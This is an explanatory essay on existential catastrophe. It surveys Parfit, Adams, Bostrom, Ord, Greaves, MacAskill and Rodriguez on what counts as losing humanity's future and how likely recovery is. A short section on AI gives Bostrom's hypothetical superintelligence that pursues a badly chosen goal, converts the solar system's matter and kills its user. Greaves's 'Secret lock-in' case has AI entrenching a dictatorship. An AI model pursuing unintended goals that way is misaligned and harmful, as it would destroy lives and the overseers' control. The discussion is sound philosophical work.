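# Permanent loss of humanity's future, and whether creating a smarter species could cause it

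## Humanity's future as something that can be lost

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity's future early or permanently destroys most of its value. An existential risk is the chance of such an event, or something that creates that chance. Human extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe. Most writers also include some disasters that people would survive, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation, though they disagree about the exact definition. The topic began in moral philosophy, and people who study nuclear war, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI) now work on it too. They share the view that a large enough disaster could take away not only its victims' lives but also everything that would have come afterwards.

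### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known statement of that thought comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, in the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In *Derek Parfit* (2020), the philosopher Jonathan Dancy ranks him among the three or four most respected moral philosophers of his time from 1984 onwards. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone.

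Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Hardly anyone disputes that peace is the best of these and the war that kills everyone is the worst. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, though he thought most people would say the opposite.

A count of the dead favours the common answer. In a world of eight billion people, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills only 80 million more, so by that measure the first step is 99 times as large. But Parfit was looking at what those last 80 million people could go on to do. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, he noted, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. Survivors could have descendants, and the descendants could carry on for much of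 the time remaining. After the total war there is nobody to do so. Parfit pictured the whole of this possible history as a single day, in which everything up to now takes a fraction of a second. (Five thousand years out of a billion comes to about 0.4 seconds.)

Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of the lesser war recover. If they never rebuilt, or died out within a century, that war would already have destroyed most of humanity's future, and the additional loss from killing everyone would be smaller. The future can also be lost without mass killing. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, points out that a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime could eliminate the possibility of worthwhile lives as effectively as annihilation. Parfit's percentages are best read as a vivid way to illustrate the difference between keeping humanity's future open and losing it.

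Parfit expected agreement from two groups who agree on little else. One consists of classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total happiness in them. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had held that destroying mankind would be the greatest of all conceivable crimes, and for a utilitarian the reason is the enormous cut in the happiness that could have existed. Members of the other group see little value in a mere sum of happiness. They care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community, and they expect the highest achievements in all of these to come in later centuries. Parfit's own example was ethics without religion, which many people had studied systematically only since the 1960s and which he therefore thought had barely started. (Some philosophers reject the ranking itself, because they doubt that lives nobody ever lives can count as a loss.)

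### A project that can continue or break off

*Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989), a critical notice of Parfit's book by the American philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams, gave a different account of why the human future matters. Adams doubted that anyone can rank whole alternative futures when they contain entirely different people, in vastly different numbers, living under quite different conditions. He proposed starting instead from a commitment people already have, to the future of humanity as a vast project, or a network of overlapping projects, that the human race generally shares.

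For Adams, humanity's future includes the hope for a more just and peaceful society. It also includes the search for scientific knowledge and philosophical understanding, which may have no end, and the development of artistic and cultural traditions, including the particular, historically accidental ones people have inherited. Adams also included people's interest in their children and grandchildren, and their hope that those grandchildren will have grandchildren of their own to care about. On this view, a policy is good or bad to the extent that it helps or hinders people in carrying all this out.

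The proposal is distinctive for the weight it gives to continuity. Adams compared the history of the species with the life of one person. Somebody who cares how their life goes cares about its shape and how its later parts grow out of the earlier ones, as well as how pleasant each moment is. Similarly, he argued, the course of human history and its connection with the present and past matter beyond the quality of life of any single population. He thought that people owe the project some loyalty, and that it deserves enough respect from outsiders that visitors from another planet who understood it would have reason not to wreck it.

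This is more a sketch than a worked-out theory. Adams gave it about two pages, said he would not explain there why caring about the project is morally obligatory, and spent most of his remaining discussion of future generations on Parfit's puzzles in Parfit's own terms. But it has the merit of describing what many people would recognise as their reason for caring about extinction, which a sum of happiness does not obviously capture.

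The rival view treats the future as a quantity of welfare. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013) uses a deliberately simple version of this view. It assumes that a person's life usually has significant positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. If these assumptions are right, the loss in a catastrophe is the value of all the lives that would otherwise have followed, and anyone willing to estimate the number of those lives can estimate the loss.

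The two views agree about ordinary extinction, with nothing afterwards, but differ in less ordinary cases. Suppose humanity settled at four billion people for the rest of its time on Earth when it could have supported eight billion equally good lives. On the simple welfare view, half the value of the future would be lost, but Adams's project would be unharmed. Adams, who gave the world's population in his own day as four billion, found it hard to see that more people would make the outcome better if they came merely as "vessels for additional happiness".

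Suppose humans die out, and several million years later an unrelated intelligent species evolves on Earth and lives as many lives, as happily, as humans would have. Measured by total welfare, little is lost apart from the years in between. However, nobody continues human science or traditions, and no human family has descendants. Adams did not discuss such a case, but his emphasis on continuity implies that the project has ended, however well the new species is doing.

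One can hold both views and treat the losses as separate items. Anders Sandberg does roughly this in *Global and existential risks*. His list of what makes an existential catastrophe bad includes the loss of living people's remaining years, all future lives, existing and future culture, and any beings who value things, as well as the break in humanity's continuity. Ord (2020), in *Existential risk*, likewise includes both the betrayal of humanity's past and the destruction of its potential. A combined list covers more losses but provides no way to weigh them against each other when they conflict.

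### Global and existential catastrophes

Much of the vocabulary for sorting disasters comes from Bostrom, who judges the seriousness of a risk by its scope, severity and probability. Scope is the size of the population at risk, ranging from one person to a region or group, the whole world, many generations, and finally all or nearly all future generations. Severity is how badly the disaster affects that population. An *imperceptible* harm is barely noticeable, an *endurable* one does serious damage without completely ruining quality of life, and a *crushing* one kills people or permanently and drastically reduces their quality of life. Scope and severity form a grid, with scope on the vertical axis and severity on the horizontal.

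A fatal car crash belongs in the cell for personal scope and crushing severity. The thinning of the ozone layer is global in scope but endurable. Human extinction belongs in the corner cell for existential risks, which are crushing in severity and affect all future generations.

A global catastrophe is a disaster of worldwide scale, whether or not humanity can recover from it. An existential catastrophe is one that humanity's prospects do not recover from. The difference has little to do with how terrible the event is for those who live through it. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classes a conventional world war and a ten-year Nazi-style empire as endurable, since humanity could eventually recover from either. He adds that such events could still be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups. The 2013 paper makes a similar point with a graph of world population over the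 previous century, on which the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust scarcely show.

The grid has a flaw, which Torres identified in a 2008 version. The steps from personal to local to global measure how many people a disaster affects at one time, while the later steps measure how long its effects last. A single scale cannot measure both. For example, a survivable mutation that one person passes on to every later generation begins as personal but lasts indefinitely, so it fits in no cell. Ageing is also hard to place, since it kills everyone without ending the human line. Torres proposes a separate axis for time. That seems right, and it shows more clearly than the original grid that worldwide reach makes a catastrophe global, but only permanent effects can make it existential.

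### How large the future might be

To put a number on what is at stake, Bostrom begins with people of the ordinary biological kind who never leave the Earth. He takes Parfit's figure of a billion more habitable years and supposes that the planet can sustain at least a billion people at a time, about an eighth of the number alive now. The rest is multiplication:

10^9 people × 10^9 years = 10^18 years of human life

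If each life lasts 100 years, then:

10^18 ÷ 100 = 10^16 lives

That is ten thousand trillion lives, more than a million for every person alive today, and the number would be slightly larger if lives were shorter. Bostrom also estimates 10^34 years of biological human life for a civilisation that spreads through space, and 10^54 years of experience for one that consists mainly of minds running on computers. These much higher figures depend on technology that does not exist. The estimate for the Earth requires no new technology, but it assumes that humanity lasts for a billion years, so it shows only what is possible.

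Other ways of valuing the loss from extinction give very different results. Rendall cites the American judge Richard Posner, who in 2004 put the cost at $600 trillion and called the figure very conservative. That is six cents a life if spread over 10^16 lives, so it can hardly include unlived lives at anything near the value people normally place on a life. Rendall also quotes an estimate that a war that kills everyone would be about a million times worse than one that kills 99 per cent, which is much closer to the scale of Bostrom's arithmetic.

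People use numbers like these in practical arguments by calculating a choice's *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one danger has a 10 per cent chance of killing a billion people, after which the world recovers, and another has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion. The expected deaths are 100 million from the first and 8 million from the second, so someone who wants to prevent deaths should work on the first. If the 10^16 future lives are also counted, the expected loss from the second danger rises to ten trillion lives, about 100,000 times the expected loss from the first.

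Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, says a broadly utilitarian donor might aim either to minimise expected deaths or to maximise humanity's long-term potential. Donors who agree on the facts can spend their money on different things, depending on which aim they choose.

The second rule is closely related to *longtermism*, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority today. Someone can agree with Parfit that extinction would be far worse than a war with survivors and still not be a longtermist, for example because they think that other duties come first or that nobody knows how to influence the distant future.

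### Terms for the argument about AI

Parfit had nuclear war in mind. Bostrom's 2002 list of possible causes of extinction included nuclear war, but also asteroid impacts, engineered viruses, and what he called badly programmed superintelligence.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. *Superintelligence* means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans across nearly all of it. Both terms describe ability, and a system can be this capable without trying to achieve anything. An *agent* has goals and chooses its actions to achieve them. People and animals are agents, and a computer program can be one, but a pocket calculator is not. *Misaligned* AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would not endorse.

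In a 2002 example by Bostrom, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem. The machine sets about turning all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, and kills the person who asked in the process. It has no ill will towards anybody, but it has a badly chosen goal and far more ability than the people who gave it that goal. Bostrom assumes here, without arguing for it, that such a large intellectual advantage would give the machine the power to do this, and much depends on whether that is true.

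The example also makes it unclear whose future is at stake. By "humanity" Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life, which can include successors who are not *Homo sapiens*. A machine that killed everyone could fit this definition, since it would be intelligent and would have come from Earth. On a welfare view, much may then depend on whether it and its descendants have lives worth living. On Adams's view, the question is whether they would carry on the human project or merely replace it. We therefore need to ask which events could end the future that Parfit described, and whether creating something more capable than ourselves is one of them.

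## What counts as an existential catastrophe

Over about twenty years, definitions of existential catastrophe have become broader and more abstract, usually because someone thought of a case that the existing wording misclassified.

### Extinction alone

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, and many people use the term this way. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* cites a research centre whose website described an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of our entire species.

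In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023; published in *The Monist* in 2024) shows that this definition needs several corrections. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only early extinction can count as the catastrophe. The definition also shouldn't depend on humans remaining the same species, because they might slowly evolve into something biologists would classify differently without anyone being worse off. It would be no catastrophe if people left an uninhabitable Earth for comfortable settlements elsewhere, but a thriving civilisation of unrelated aliens would not make up for the loss of everyone here. The corrected definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient, meaning able to feel.

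This still leaves out much of what worries people. Greaves mentions a war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. She also mentions climate change that doesn't bring extinction any closer but permanently lowers the number of people the Earth can support.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming stops for decades and humanity dies out. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption, although the regime had already done the worst of the damage. They conclude that the concept must cover more than extinction, but recommend that anyone who means extinction say "extinction risk",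 which people understand without explanation.

### Bostrom's four classes and Ord's three

Bostrom's definitions have covered more than extinction from the start. In 2002 he defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 definition covers the premature extinction of such life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". If humanity instead realises a reasonably large part of its potential and then dies out because the universe can no longer support life, Bostrom counts that as an existential success.

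The 2013 paper sorts existential catastrophes by how far humanity gets towards *technological maturity*, the state of having nearly all the productive power and control over nature that is feasible. In *human extinction*, humanity dies out before reaching that state. In *permanent stagnation*, people survive but never reach it. Their civilisation might collapse and never recover, level off far below maturity, or collapse and recover repeatedly.

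In *flawed realisation*, humanity reaches maturity, but in a dismal way that nobody can later fix. It might never use its powers well. Bostrom imagines unconscious machines replacing people, which would leave great wealth and nobody to enjoy it. Or it might use them well for a while, but with a defect, such as a split into rival factions, that makes decline inevitable. In *subsequent ruination*, a civilisation reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them, perhaps to hostile aliens. Bostrom includes this class for completeness, since people today can affect it only by getting the earlier stages right.

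These classes replaced four from the 2002 paper: *bangs* (sudden extinction), *crunches* (humanity survives but never develops into something greater), *shrieks* (it does develop, but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable) and *whimpers* (an advanced civilisation gradually loses what is valuable). The first three correspond roughly to extinction, stagnation and flawed realisation. The 2013 scheme splits the whimpers, placing competition that slowly erodes a civilisation's values under flawed realisation and conquest by aliens under subsequent ruination.

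*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts catastrophes by which features of the future become fixed. *Extinction* leaves a world without humans, and *unrecoverable collapse* leaves one without civilisation. In an *unrecoverable dystopia*, civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. The two schemes match as follows.

| Bostrom's class | What happens | Nearest of Ord's classes |
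|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Extinction |
| Permanent stagnation, by unrecovered collapse | Civilisation falls and nobody rebuilds it | Unrecoverable collapse |
| Permanent stagnation, by recurrent collapse | Civilisation falls and recovers again and again | Unrecoverable collapse, loosely |
| Permanent stagnation, by plateauing | Progress stops far below maturity | Unrecoverable dystopia, loosely |
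| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity but achieves little of the possible value | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| Subsequent ruination | A mature civilisation with good prospects loses them | Any of the three, depending on how it ends |

Ord classifies a lasting world dictatorship as a dystopia, whatever its level of technology. Bostrom classifies it as permanent stagnation if the regime blocks further technology before reaching technological maturity, and as flawed realisation if it reaches maturity first.

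Plateauing fits Ord's scheme least well, because a world that stayed forever as it is now would not obviously be terrible. In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Ord still counts this as an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential is far greater than its present state. He compares it to parents choosing not to educate a child. The child does not suffer immediately, but the choice may have ruined the life they could have had.

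### What "potential" means

Ord's general definition of an existential catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", is shorter than Bostrom's. He does not mention extinction separately because extinction would destroy that potential. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out that he does not mean to exclude other animals or successors to *Homo sapiens*. He deliberately leaves open how the range of possible futures determines humanity's potential.

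Greaves considers three definitions of potential. The first is the value of the best future that is still possible, which an event could reduce by putting the best futures out of humanity's reach. But hardly any future ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, there would be a minute probability that a random quantum fluctuation would restore humanity, down to the last atom, so under this definition extinction would not reduce humanity's potential at all.

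Greaves's other, less fanciful counterexample is a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, though there is about a 1 per cent chance that people will overthrow it. The best future is still possible, so potential in this sense has not fallen. She thinks, reasonably, that such a small chance of escape should not stop the takeover from counting as an existential catastrophe.

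Potential could also be defined as how well things would go, on average, if humanity followed the best available course. Greaves rejects this definition because, in many of the feared outcomes, the problem is that people would not follow that course. For example, a dictatorship might still leave an excellent future open to humanity if the best course included the dictators resigning.

That leaves expected value, which falls as good futures become less likely. Greaves argues that a definition in terms of potential, once made precise in a sensible way, is equivalent to one in terms of expected value. She would rather use expected value explicitly.

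Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider a regime that takes over and that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out something we should avoid for all the same reasons. If it is one and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent, although Bostrom's definition requires it to be. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

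Suppose the future's expected value was 100 before the takeover and is 5 afterwards, because there is a 5 per cent chance of escape. If the regime then crushes the last resistance, the expected value falls from 5 to 0. Humanity has suffered two existential catastrophes, since each event removed most of the expected value that remained at the time. If the resistance wins instead, the expected value returns to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a gain an *existential eucatastrophe*, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They give the origin of life as a past example.

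Participants in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* raised two objections to the definition. The first was that much of the future's expected value may come from a small chance that humanity spreads through the galaxy. An event that removed only this chance would then be an existential catastrophe, even if billions of people went on living good lives on Earth. One participant hesitated to call that a catastrophe, while another thought it was exactly the kind of case Bostrom had in mind. The second objection was that the definition depends entirely on the word "value", which it doesn't explain.

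The second point is correct, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord openly accept it. They use "value" to mean whatever we care about and want in the world. This could be a sum of welfare or the continuation of Adams's human project, though Adams gave no way to quantify the latter.

### Actual loss and expected loss

Expected value depends on how things look in advance. Greaves takes seriously a definition based instead on the value that an event actually removes. On this definition, an existential catastrophe causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value by what would disappear if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The pleasures of distant aliens are not counted, because they would exist either way.

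Nobody can therefore be certain, at the time, whether an existential catastrophe has happened. A takeover that looks permanent may collapse after ten years, in which case it was not an existential catastrophe. Greaves does not think this is a serious problem, since people could still say the risk had been high.

If events are judged by the value they actually remove, even an ordinary good deed could be an existential catastrophe. Helping someone cross the road, for example, might cause a small delay that changes who meets whom and when they have children. Different people would then come to exist, and a century later this could lead to a permanent totalitarian takeover.

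Greaves calls this "arguably a little strange" but does not treat it as a refutation. It gives nobody a reason to stop helping people across roads, because refusing to help is just as likely to lead to disaster. Still, it seems more natural to say that a harmless act happened to cause a catastrophe.

Counting only the harm contained in the event itself would give that answer. This works fairly well for the Boxing Day tsunami, since the deaths it caused were part of the event. But it would exclude the cases the concept is meant to cover, because nearly all the loss from a takeover or early extinction comes in the centuries afterwards.

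Another way is to count only losses that someone could reasonably have predicted. Greaves observes that this is already close to using expected value, so one might as well use expected value itself. Helping a stranger doesn't change the expected value of the future, while a totalitarian takeover greatly lowers it, regardless of how either turns out.

### Conditioning and imaging

Calculating an expected value requires probabilities. Greaves prefers *evidential* probabilities, which measure how likely something is given all the evidence a person has at a particular time. To decide whether an event is a catastrophe by these probabilities, one has to compare the current outlook with the outlook on the supposition that the event occurs. Simply checking whether the outlook gets worse over time would not work for extinction, because nobody would be left whose evidence could change. There is more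 than one way to suppose that an event occurs.

*Conditioning* on an event means supposing you have learned that it happened and revising your beliefs about everything it is a sign of, including its causes. *Counterfactual imaging* means taking each way the world might be, supposing that the event happens there, and working out what would follow from it, with everything else left as it was. If you condition on a barometer having fallen, you should expect a storm, but imaging on the same event gives you no reason to expect one, because pushing the needle down with your finger wouldn't cause a storm.

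Greaves shows why this matters with a case she calls *Secret lock-in*. A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. People organise a resistance and reasonably hope to win. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows this. Then everyone else finds compelling evidence that the regime is permanent. It seems clear that the takeover was the catastrophe, and that finding the evidence only made people aware of it.

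Suppose a permanent dictatorship is worth 0, a successful rebellion is worth 100, and the public evidence gives a 20 per cent chance that the regime is permanent. The outlook is then 80. If people condition on finding compelling evidence that the regime is permanent, that probability rises to perhaps 99 per cent and the outlook falls to 1, so the discovery itself would count as an existential catastrophe. If they image on it, the probability stays at 20 per cent, because finding evidence does not make a regime permanent. In the other 80 per cent of cases, the evidence would be misleading. The outlook therefore stays at 80, and the discovery does not count as an existential catastrophe.

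Philosophers disagree over the same distinction in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which one choice is evidence of a good outcome but doesn't cause it. Greaves chooses imaging, though she admits that someone could accept the odd verdict about the discovery without misdirecting any money or effort.

Imaging still leaves a difficulty. If a permanent dictatorship had taken power in 2010 and everybody had known about it ever since, the evidence in 2023 would already include the takeover. Supposing that it happened would then change nothing, so by this test it would seem not to have been a catastrophe. Greaves replies that we can judge an event by the evidence people had just before it.

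Greaves also considers a definition that avoids the problem by using objective chances, such as the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, which President Kennedy put at between one in three and even. An existential catastrophe would then be a large fall over time in expected value, calculated from those chances, whether or not anyone noticed. But the same event may have different chances in physics, psychology and political science, so the definition would have to specify which ones count. She finds this an unhelpful complication, though she thinks others might reasonably accept it.

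### The formula and an example

With these choices made, the test is a comparison between two losses. Let E(now) be the expected value of the future as things stand. Let E(C) be its expected value on the supposition, by imaging, that the event C happens, and let E(X) be the same for immediate and painless extinction. The threshold α is a large fraction, smaller than 1. The event is an existential catastrophe if:

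E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

The left side is what the event would cost, and the part in square brackets is what extinction would cost.

For a simple example, set the value of extinction at 0, the present outlook at 100 and the threshold at one half. An event then has to cost more than 50 to qualify. Suppose a nuclear war would leave a 90 per cent chance of full recovery, and that a failed recovery is worth as little as extinction. The outlook after the war is:

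0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

The war lowers the outlook by 10 and is not an existential catastrophe, though it may kill billions of people. A worse war that leaves only a 30 per cent chance of recovery lowers the outlook by 70, to 30, so it is an existential catastrophe.

Even if the survivors of the worse war recover, the war was still an existential catastrophe, and their recovery may be a eucatastrophe. Under a definition based on actual loss, the war would not count as an existential catastrophe if they recovered.

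An event can also be worse than extinction. If a regime took over and made most future lives so miserable that the value of the future fell from 100 to −50, the loss would be 150, compared with 100 if extinction reduced it to zero.

### How large the loss must be

At a threshold of 90 per cent, the worse war in the example would no longer qualify. Greaves thinks either 90 or 50 per cent would be reasonable. She agrees that the choice is vague or arbitrary, but considers this an advantage because the ordinary concept is vague in the same way. Ord also leaves the threshold vague, though he says the greater part of humanity's potential must be gone, with very little remaining. That sounds closer to 90 per cent than to 50. Convergence Analysis would add "the vast majority" to his definition to make this clear.

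A threshold for existential catastrophe can mislead if people forget about the losses below it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a world in which small terrorist groups could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. Forming a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also make the world more authoritarian and less diverse, lowering the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at every later time. If a future without either problem is worth 100, refusing the government gives an expected value of 99 and forming it gives 95. Forming the government is therefore the worse choice, even though the 5 per cent loss is far below any plausible threshold.

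Bostrom's answer to this, which the same paper quotes, is that the concept is most useful if the likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they are spread evenly in between. It hardly matters where the line is drawn if it falls within a wide gap. But if there is no gap, a line at 50 per cent separates losses of 49 and 51 per cent, which are almost equally bad. Anyone making a decision would then do better to consider the size of the loss than whether it counts as an existential catastrophe.

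### Slow losses

None of the main definitions requires an existential catastrophe to be sudden. The whimpers in Bostrom's 2002 paper are gradual by definition, and he thought they could matter now because choices in the near future might start a process that nobody could later stop. Ord dates a climate catastrophe to the point of no return, though its worst effects might come long after this century. Convergence Analysis adds that humanity's potential could disappear without anyone noticing.

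Under the expected-value test, whether a gradual decline counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on how we divide it into events. Suppose the expected value of humanity's future starts at 100, and each decade the erosion of good government removes a tenth of what remains. After seven decades, about 48 is left. If the threshold is a loss of one half, this decline qualifies only if we treat the seven decades as one event, because each decade's loss is only a tenth.

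Greaves finds it natural, though not compulsory, to require that an event involve something actually happening. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, while humanity's never founding one is not. Something that made such settlements much less likely could still be an existential catastrophe. Greaves does not say how long an event may last, but seventy years of decline would seem to qualify because a great deal happens in them, whereas simply failing to improve would not.

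Bostrom's definition is more demanding. Cotton-Barratt and Ord read it as comparing humanity's future with the most optimistic one humanity could reach, so that failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. They find it more natural to speak of events than of things that never happen.

### Value judgements

Bostrom's concept of existential catastrophe is only partly free of value judgements. He defines extinction and permanent stagnation descriptively, so one can tell whether humanity has died out or stopped short of technological maturity without deciding what is good. Flawed realisation and subsequent ruination do require a judgement about value. He compares the concept to democracy. One can see that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy without a political theory, but harder cases require taking a position.

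For Bostrom, a future could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone chose it. He imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes. People might unanimously choose one that seemed the most desirable but was in fact dismally flawed. He also denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition, because one might prevent another that would have been worse.

Greaves, by contrast, defines an existential catastrophe as a large loss of expected value, so value is part of the definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had each suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition might be useful, for instance because some scientists avoid openly evaluative terms. She was not convinced. The only purely descriptive definition anyone has offered is premature extinction, which is too narrow. She suggests that scientists could keep the general concept as it is and study particular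 dangers in more neutral language.

Her formula also assumes that extinction would be very bad. Some people deny this, because they give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, or because of what humans do to other animals. Suppose they are right and the future is worth −20, against 0 for extinction. The right side of the inequality is then negative, so even an event that changes nothing counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves recognises that such people would need a different benchmark. They may still want a concept of existential catastrophe, since most of them would regard a permanent worldwide tyranny as one.

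She does allow a definition to include some descriptive conditions that narrow it to the cases people fear in practice. In one example, which she calls unrealistic, a powerful sadist creates more people this century than one would expect to live from 2200 onwards, and tortures them all. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. The lost value could equal the loss from extinction, so the formula counts this as an existential catastrophe.

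Greaves's preferred definition requires "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity", and she adds a condition to exclude cases like the sadist's. The harm to the sadist's victims is also permanent in one sense, since nothing can undo it, so she measures humanity's outlook again from each later date. From 2200 onwards, the outlook is as good as it would have been without the sadist, whereas after extinction it never improves.

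## What makes a loss permanent

Whether a loss is permanent depends largely on who is left to repair it. If humans went extinct, only another species could build a civilisation, whereas the survivors of a collapse might rebuild. A lasting tyranny could leave plenty of people, and even great wealth, but nobody both willing and able to end it.

### Whether another civilisation would follow extinction

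Human extinction might not end civilisation permanently. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers a catastrophe that kills every human but spares most other mammals. The Earth would remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and he thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that in that time another species would develop high intelligence, a culture that accumulates knowledge, and enough technology to rebuild civilisation. If none did, or if the catastrophe had killed all life on Earth, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50 per cent.

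If we round his first guess down to 50 per cent, the possibilities are:

Another species on Earth rebuilds: 0.5
No species rebuilds, but aliens arrive: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
Nobody ever comes: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Suppose also that a replacement civilisation would be as good as ours, on average. The loss from extinction is then a quarter of what it would be if nobody could replace us, which is how MacAskill arrives at his example of a value "75% lower". A quarter of Bostrom's 10^16 future lives on Earth is still more than 300,000 lives for every person now alive.

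Both probabilities are personal guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. The loss from extinction would be 81 per cent of the original figure if each probability were 10 per cent, but only 1 per cent if each were 90 per cent. The calculation also ignores the time a new species would take to evolve.

The loss also depends on how good the replacements would be. If they were half as good as a human civilisation, extinction would reduce the future's value by about 63 per cent instead of 25. If they were more than a third better, extinction would be an improvement on average. MacAskill therefore points out that anyone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of the long-term future must believe both that a human future would be better than an empty universe and that the alternatives would not be much better than us.

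Bostrom replied to this kind of argument in his 2013 paper that it is very far from certain that a new intelligent species would evolve, and less likely still if the catastrophe also killed the great apes and our other close relatives. He added that such a species might lack the qualities we have reason to value. Intelligence may be necessary for a good future, but it isn't sufficient, because a species could build cities and telescopes and still have little capacity for happiness or friendship. He therefore counts all premature human extinction as an existential catastrophe, though he accepts that some theories of value would regard certain cases as fairly harmless.

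This reply lowers the value we should expect from a replacement, but not to zero. If total welfare is what matters, some discount for replacements seems right, though nobody knows how large it should be.

### Whether the survivors of a collapse would rebuild

Bostrom expects recovery from a collapse by default, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why nobody would rebuild. He suggests that the catastrophe might permanently destroy a critical resource or irreversibly damage the human gene pool. Or someone might discover a way for tiny groups to bring down civilisation, and the knowledge might survive until civilisation had fallen.

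The most obvious reason a loss would be permanent is that too few people survive. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez studied whether a collapse would lead to extinction fairly directly, rather than after centuries of stagnation or through a second catastrophe. She defines a collapse as nearly all of the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power, water supply and effective government, failing at once for more than six months. She considered catastrophes of three sizes.

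| People killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90 per cent | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99 per cent | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

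She estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. Parfit's lesser war would leave a thousand times as many survivors as the upper end of that range.

In her mildest case, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse. If it did, people would first live on stored food and other goods, and fight over them. The remaining supplies would support fewer people for one to ten years, giving them time to learn to hunt, gather or farm. She expects several tens of millions to survive indefinitely.

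One historical example is less encouraging. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition, stranded in the Arctic, slowly died because they did not know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. Most people in a modern city know even less about feeding themselves. But Rodriguez points out that one to two billion people are probably subsistence farmers. Even if only a tenth of the farmers who survived the catastrophe could keep farming, she expects that more than 50 million people would have the knowledge and resources they needed.

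For humanity to die out, every separate group of survivors would have to fail. Suppose there are 8 million survivors, in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is:

0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003

The chance is about 1 in 3,000. It rises to 45 per cent with 80 groups of 100,000 and to 92 per cent with eight groups of a million, but Rodriguez finds it implausible that such large groups would each be so likely to die out.

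She acknowledges that the calculation underestimates the risk if the groups' fates are linked. For example, if one disease has a 10 per cent chance of reaching and killing every group, extinction is at least 10 per cent likely however many groups there are. Her argument is therefore stronger for famine and local conflict than for anything that could spread to all the survivors.

Enough people would also need to survive to avoid dying out from inbreeding or bad luck. Rodriguez puts this minimum at between 100 and 1,000, with a sufficient balance of the sexes. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, report her conclusion that as few as 300 could restore the population. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, cite estimates from 150 to 40,000. They mention evidence that bands of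 perhaps 70 people founded the populations of the Americas and Polynesia, but caution that a group this small might not last long in a damaged world. Survivors scattered across distant bunkers would not help much, because they could not have children together.

### Farming, industry and repeated collapse

To restore civilisation, survivors would need both agriculture and industry, because modern technology depends on them. Baum and colleagues think survivors would probably keep agriculture or soon recover it. Survivors would remember that farming works, and they could use instructions from libraries and crops and animals that earlier farmers had spent thousands of years improving. However, modern farming has damaged some soils and used up much of the accessible phosphorus, an important fertiliser.

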